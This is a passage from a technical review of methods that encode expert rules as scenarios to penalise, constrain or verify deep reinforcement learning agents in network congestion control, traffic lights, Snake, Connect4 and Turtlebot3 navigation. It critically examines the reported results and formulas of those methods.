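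The engineers also have to choose what the questions may be about, such as the difference between two successive readings or the average of several. Carmel and Katz call this choice a grammar. When they gave the traffic system the grammar they had designed for the game Snake, the tree became twice as deep and much harder to read.

Their penalty multiplies a positive reward by a number m between 0 and 1 and divides a negative reward by m, which makes it more negative. In Snake, where the player steers a growing snake towards apples, eating an apple earns 10 points and moving away from one earns −1. With m = 0.1, a move away that the tree flags earns −10, which cancels out the points from eating an apple.

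| System | Undesirable behaviour | Change in its frequency | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Lowering the rate when the network is in good condition | down about 60% | none or a gain | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | down about 89.4% | gain | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | Turning off course for an apple with no obstacle nearby | down about 93% | loss of about 1.5% | about 1% |

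Carmel and Katz trained between three and five models for each value of m, so these results depend less on luck than the comparison of two Aurora agents does. The gains in reward are unsurprising because the behaviour Carmel and Katz targeted already worked against the agent's goal, as they say of the traffic system. A rule that conflicts with the goal, like the limit on rate increases, is a harder test. They attribute the small loss in Snake to too harsh a penalty, but the cause might instead be that a long snake sometimes has to turn away from an apple to avoid trapping itself.

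The experiments don't test the claim that people need not know the rule, because Carmel and Katz used fixed criteria to label their pairs, about 22,000 for Aurora and 96,000 for the traffic lights. For Aurora, they looked for cuts in the sending rate when delays were very low and the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all ten recent intervals. That is a generous definition of good conditions, since at a ratio of 1.2 one packet in six hasn't arrived. The resulting tree had thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so it recovered a rule that Carmel and Katz already had. They plan a double-blind trial of the labelling and of how people read the trees, which would be more informative.

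The Aurora tree also recovered the rule imperfectly, despite its accuracy of over 99.5%. It tested packet ratios and the chosen action but not delay, even though low delay was part of the criterion. Delay and packet ratios presumably moved together in the recorded data, so leaving out delay barely affected the accuracy. If delays started to rise before packets went missing, the tree could penalise the agent for sensibly slowing down. An engineer who reads the tree might notice that delay is missing, which is a good argument for using a readable model.

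Carmel and Katz compare their method with VIPER, an earlier technique that builds a decision tree to imitate an entire network. In the traffic system, their retrained network behaved badly less often than VIPER's tree, but VIPER's tree earned slightly more reward. The reward result contradicts their summary, which says that their method earned more in both systems they compared. They also point out that their tree had 511 nodes and VIPER's had 3,139, but VIPER's tree has to choose every action, while theirs only has to recognise bad ones.

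A tree of this kind evaluates one situation and one action at a time, so it cannot take earlier actions into account unless the network's input contains them. The scenario in the rate-increase experiment kept track of earlier actions but had no information about the network's condition. Carmel and Katz suggest labelling whole sequences and replacing the trees with scenarios.

### Drafting scenarios with a language model

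Berzack and Katz address a different step, turning a rule stated in plain words into a correct scenario. They use a language model to help write the program, but the model has no role once the program is running. Their method is a way to develop software and does not guard or restrict a language model.

The developer starts by listing the required behaviours in ordinary language and asking the model whether any are missing. The model then needs an introduction to scenario programming, because there is little about it online. The developer asks for one scenario at a time, since requests for several at once tended to produce bloated or inconsistent code. For Connect4, Berzack and Katz began with the rules of the game and then moved on to strategies.

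After each batch of strategies, the developers ran a model checker to look for games that the opponent could still win. In one of these, the opponent had three discs in a diagonal with an empty slot at each end, and the program could fill only one. The language model didn't find the problem in the record of the game. Once the developers explained it, the model wrote a scenario to prevent such positions. They could also keep a lost game as a test by writing a scenario that forces the same moves, then check later whether the loss was still possible.

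The program won every game it played, but at most 12 of those games were distinct. It played ten games against an opponent with a little randomness. The other two opponents are deterministic, as is the program, so each rematch against them repeated the same game. The program also moved first, and the first player in Connect4 can always win with perfect play.

The proofs cover less of the game but are much stronger where they apply, because they hold whatever the opponent does. The model checker could not search all of Connect4's positions, so Berzack and Katz ran it from only six, each reached by a fixed sequence of opening moves. At least one of these positions was already decisive because the opponent could not block two threats at once. Berzack and Katz acknowledge that the program can still lose from other openings.

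The project also led them to change what a block means. Some strategies blocked a move because it would help the opponent later, even when it would win the game immediately. Since a block always overrode a request, the program had to pass up the win. Berzack and Katz therefore added priorities for individual events to BPpy, an idea that came from the language model. A scenario can now place a "soft" block, which another scenario can override by requesting the event with a higher priority, or a "hard" block, which nothing can override. Soft blocks suit game strategy, where most advice has exceptions. But if a safety rule were written as a soft block, any scenario could override it with a higher-priority request, so a developer would have to check the priorities in every scenario to be sure the rule held.

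## Treating rules as limits on a robot's training

Yerushalmi and colleagues used a fixed penalty for each violation and had to find a workable size for it by experiment. In a later method that Davide Corsi developed with Yerushalmi, Katz and others, the developers decide how often the agent may break each rule, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. Corsi and colleagues released a preprint in 2022, presented a revised version at the ICONIP conference in 2024, and published it in 2025.

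### Counting violations apart from the reward

As in the penalty method, the scenarios follow the agent's actions during training, but the reward stays as it is. When the agent picks an action that rule k blocks, the training program adds one to a separate cost for that rule:

cₖ = 1 if rule k blocks the action, and 0 otherwise

Adding these up over an episode gives the number of times the agent broke the rule. Write Cₖ(π) for the average of that number under a policy π, J(π) for the average total reward, and dₖ for the limit that the developers set. Training then looks for the policy that solves

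maximise J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every rule k

Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. With episodes of 100 steps and a limit of 2 violations per episode, the agent may break the rule on 2% of its steps. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy that breaks the rule 50 times in one episode out of 25, and never in the other 24, also satisfies it.

A standard way to solve such problems gives each rule a weight λₖ of zero or more, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything into one quantity:

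L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σₖ λₖ(Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Training changes the policy to increase L and changes the multipliers to decrease it. The published formula reverses these two directions, presumably by misprint, which would train the robot to minimize its reward. Suppose the limit is 2 and the agent averages 12 violations. The excess of 10 pushes the multiplier up, so violations weigh more in the next round of training. Once the average drops below 2, the multiplier falls again, possibly to zero, and training puts little pressure on the agent to reduce violations of that rule further. Corsi and colleagues therefore call the cost a "budget".

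### How the multipliers share the weight

The plain version of this worked badly for them. Training was unstable and tended to reduce violations but hurt performance on the task, because the multipliers can grow very quickly while the agent is still untrained. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the standard method can become unstable when there are several constraints.

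Corsi and colleagues therefore gave the reward a weight of its own, α, and rescaled the weights so that they add up to one. If λ̃ₖ is the multiplier before rescaling, then

λₖ = λ̃ₖ / (2 Σⱼ λ̃ⱼ)

α = 1 − Σₖ λₖ

If three rules have multipliers of 3, 1 and 0, the sum is 4, so the rescaled weights are 3/8, 1/8 and 0, and the reward gets the remaining 1/2. Multipliers of 0.03, 0.01 and 0 give the same result. As printed, the formula gives the rules together half the weight whenever any multiplier is above zero, even if the agent exceeds its limit only slightly. The accompanying text requires only that the rules together get at most half. The code may therefore rescale the multipliers only when their sum is above one half. If so, the smaller multipliers would stay unchanged and the reward would keep a weight of 0.96.

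The version they ran affects how heavily the agent is penalized for breaking a rule. Each violation of rule k reduces the agent's reward by λₖ/α units, provided that reward and cost enter the calculation on the same scale. Under the printed formula, these penalties always add up to 1. With a single rule, the penalty is 1 whenever the multiplier is positive, so the procedure meant to find the right penalty would only switch a fixed one on and off. With three equally weighted rules, each penalty is a third of a unit.

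The 2022 preprint also describes starting the multipliers at zero and delaying their first update. This lets the agent learn something about the task before the rules affect its training, which probably helps with the problem that large penalties caused in the Aurora experiment.

### The robot and its three rules

The test was the Turtlebot3 navigation task. The small network has nine inputs (seven lidar distances and the target's distance and direction), two layers of 32 units, and one output for each of the three actions. The robot turns 30° at a time. The agents trained in a simulator with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

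At each step, the robot's reward is three times the distance it moved closer to the target, minus 0.001. It gets 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Turning on the spot brings the robot no closer, so the direct penalty for a useless turn is only 0.001, a thousandth of the penalty for a collision. Discounting adds some pressure to hurry, but it still isn't surprising that agents trained this way waste a lot of turns.

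Corsi and colleagues wrote three rules against this:

- **No back-and-forth turning.** After a left turn, the scenario blocks right turns until the robot moves forward, and vice versa.
- **No turn over 180°.** The scenario counts consecutive left turns and blocks another once the counter reaches 7, because seven turns make 210°. The same applies to right turns.
- **No turning when the way is clear.** If the target is straight ahead and the front lidar beam detects nothing, the scenario blocks both turns.

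These rules concern wasted or unpredictable motion. None of them forbids a collision, and the robot learns to avoid obstacles only from the reward. The last rule could even discourage avoiding an obstacle, because turning away from one just outside the front beam counts as a violation when the target is straight ahead.

The other two rules can also conflict. After a long series of left turns, one rule blocks another left turn while the other still blocks a right turn, so the robot can only move forward, perhaps into a wall. This should be rare, because six turns are enough for a robot in a dead end to face the way it came. When it happens, treating the rules as limits on training has a clear advantage over enforcing them as guards, because the robot can still turn and break a rule once.

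### Fewer wasted turns and more arrivals

Corsi and colleagues trained agents from more than 100 random starting points for each method. With only the back-and-forth rule active, about 95% of runs ended at the target without a collision, compared with about 87% for ordinary PPO. Agents trained with all three rules also succeeded more often than ordinary PPO agents. The ordinary agents turned back and forth about 13 times per episode, turned too far about 3 times, and turned when the way was clear about 17 times. With the rules, all three behaviours almost disappeared.

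Corsi and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge led the training to better policies. A more specific reason may be that the rule against turning back and forth helps the robot do its task by removing one of the main ways to fail. A run in which the robot gets stuck alternating between left and right turns counts as a failure, and Amir and colleagues found that 214 of the 260 PPO networks they checked for the same task could enter such a loop. In the Aurora experiment, where the rule conflicted with the task, obeying it made learning much slower.

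The size of the improvement is also a little uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Corsi and colleagues report that the ordinary reward produced agents with a success rate of about 95%. Most likely this figure describes the better agents, while 87% is the average over all of them. If so, the rules make good agents more common without improving the best ones.

They also compared their method with fixed penalties of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5 per violation. At 0.1, the agents succeeded often but kept breaking the rules. At 1.0 they broke the rules less but reached the target too seldom. The new method matched the better penalty on each measure. In a summary chart, however, Corsi and colleagues compare success rates only with the penalty of 1.0 and violations only with the penalty of 0.1, so each panel shows the weaker competitor. (A separate chart has all three penalties for both measures.)

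The larger problem is that they tested no penalty between 0.1 and 1.0, a tenfold gap. A penalty of about 0.3, roughly what the printed formula gives to three equally weighted rules, might have done well on both measures. So the experiment shows that the size of a fixed penalty matters a lot, but not that every fixed penalty would have failed. The better argument for treating rules as limits is that developers can interpret the number they have to choose. It is easier to decide that a robot may turn back and forth twice per trip than to decide how much reward to subtract for each such turn.

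### Checking the finished networks

Even with low averages, a network might still break a rule in some situation that the test runs didn't include, so Corsi and colleagues used formal verification to look for such situations. From each method, they selected 60 networks with success rates above 85% and checked each network against each rule, allowing up to 36 hours per check.

Checking a rule that covers several steps is difficult because the tool has to analyze several decisions in a row and account for how each one changes the next input. Amir and colleagues had solved this problem for this robot. Its lidar beams are 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. If the seven readings are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. The tool can therefore link the inputs without a map of the surroundings.

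| Rule | Training | Proved compliant | Shown to violate | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No back-and-forth turning | Ordinary | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| No back-and-forth turning | With rules | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| No turn over 180° | Ordinary | 0 | 51 | 9 |
| No turn over 180° | With rules | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Ordinary | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| No turning when clear | With rules | 34 | 9 | 17 |

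The strongest result in the work is that no ordinary network provably followed any of the rules, while more than half of the networks trained with the rules followed each one for every input the tool considered. This is also much better evidence than the violation counts for Aurora.

But the table contradicts the strongest descriptions of the method. The 2022 preprint says that the trained policies "strictly adhere" to the rules, although its limitations section is more cautious. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Executable Specifications*, the summary of Yerushalmi's doctoral research, says that verification confirmed that the agents "comply (in full)". In fact, 22 of the 60 networks could still turn back and forth, and 9 could turn when the way was clear. The table also doesn't show how many networks follow all three rules. The number that provably do is at most 34 and could be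 zero.

PPO produces a probability for each action, and Amir and colleagues verified such policies as if the robot always took the most probable one. If Corsi and colleagues did the same, a network that passed verification could still break a rule on a robot that picks its actions at random, as Ashrov and Katz's robot did. On the other hand, a violation in the table may involve a combination of readings that the robot would hardly ever encounter.

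The revised paper is more modest, calling a policy with zero cost "almost impossible". It bases this on *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024). They tested 25 agents in a simple grid world for 500 episodes each and recorded no collisions. Verification still found that less than 0.1% of all possible inputs would make the agents move into an obstacle. When the agents started near those inputs, they collided in about 1% to 2% of runs. In a robot navigation task, the collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% near the unsafe inputs. The set of unsafe inputs also shifted as training continued, so correcting the network for some inputs could make it fail on others.

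Of the 180 checks on networks trained with the Turtlebot3 rules, 113 proved that the network follows the rule, so "almost impossible" is too pessimistic for these rules. But training can't guarantee that any particular network will follow them. Developers who need a compliant network can train many and keep those that pass, but the method then depends on verification, which becomes much harder as networks grow.

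### Rules about the past

The method also has a theoretical gap. PPO and similar algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, including the reward and the cost. A rule about earlier actions can break this assumption. Suppose the robot gets the same nine readings once after turning left and once after moving forward. Turning right has a cost of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the network receives the same input in both.

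Corsi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving a rule against four left turns in a row as an example, and leave it to future work. If the target is 150° to the left, the robot needs five left turns to face it. After three, the target is 60° to the left, and the rule forbids a fourth left turn. But if the robot has just moved forward and the target is 60° to the left, it should turn left. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

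The paper's own rules are easier to satisfy, which helps explain how so many networks could pass. A network that always turns the shorter way towards the target will rarely need to reverse direction or turn more than 180°. Each turn also changes the target's direction relative to the robot by 30°, which partly makes up for the network's lack of memory. The good results for these rules are therefore weak evidence about rules that really require the agent to remember something.

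*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, a 2026 paper on training agents to meet timed requirements, warns more generally that cost functions that depend on history can destabilise learning or even stop it from converging, particularly in the family of algorithms that includes PPO. The usual remedy is to add recent history to the agent's input, but the number of possible states can then become unmanageable.

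Scenarios offer a more compact remedy, because each one already keeps track of the part of the past that its rule needs. If q is the current state of all the scenarios and Bₖ(q) is the set of actions that rule k blocks there, the cost becomes

cₖ(s, q, a) = 1 if a is in Bₖ(q), and 0 otherwise

This depends only on the present, as long as the agent's input includes q as well as s. For the Turtlebot3, three extra inputs would probably be enough: the direction of the last turn since the robot moved forward, the number of consecutive left turns, and the number of consecutive right turns. Storing the last seven sets of readings instead would take 63.

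Katz and his co-authors have used this idea elsewhere. In the pancake program from *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the network's input consists of the scenarios' local variables. When the number of mixtures of each kind rose from 200 to 500, the time needed to learn a valid sequence stayed between 15 and 20 seconds, because the number of variables didn't change. The time for a conventional search rose from roughly two minutes to 15 minutes. Nobody has yet combined this idea with the cost method on the robot. If someone did, the scenarios would have to keep running after training to supply the extra inputs, so the developers could also use them as guards with little additional work.

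Other researchers have trained agents using both Lagrange multipliers and an expanded state. In *ILCL* (2025), the expanded state records progress through a temporal-logic formula. Whether the formula is satisfied may be known only at the end of a run, so the method also spreads the cost over individual steps. It learns the formulas from demonstrations. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds variables that store the relevant history, then applies multipliers. One variable tracks time, because the objective discounts later steps and the constraint doesn't. These papers make it plausible that the memory problem can be solved for scenarios too, but neither tests scenarios.

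### Conflicting, changing and rare violations

Corsi and colleagues list several other situations in which their method may fail. If rules conflict with each other or with the task, the agent may become over-cautious, an objection they also raise against shields. If a rule or its limit changes during training, the method cannot adapt. If the agent seldom breaks a rule, it gets too little feedback to learn from.

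That last weakness is the most serious for safety, because the worst accidents tend to be rare. Suppose an agent breaks a critical rule once in 1,000 episodes and the limit is one violation in 100. Its violation rate is well below the limit, so the multiplier goes to zero and training stops penalizing violations. Developers can lower the limit, but then they need thousands of episodes to check whether the agent meets it.

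One way around this is to correct actions during training instead of waiting for violations. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), the training program calculates a correction while the agent still has tasks to complete and adds it to the agent's chosen action before the action takes effect. The program also starts each round from a state in which the requirements can be met, which avoids some conflicts. However, the developers need to know enough about how the system moves to calculate the corrections.

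It is also unclear how well the cost method works with many rules. Corsi and colleagues tested it with one rule and with three, and leave larger sets for future work. Under the printed formula, 50 equally weighted rules would share half the weight, so each violation would offset only 0.02 units of reward. In their comparison, a fixed penalty of 0.1 was already too small to stop the robot from turning back and forth. The multipliers can shift weight to the rules the agent breaks most, but that doesn't help much early in training, when the agent is likely to break most of them.
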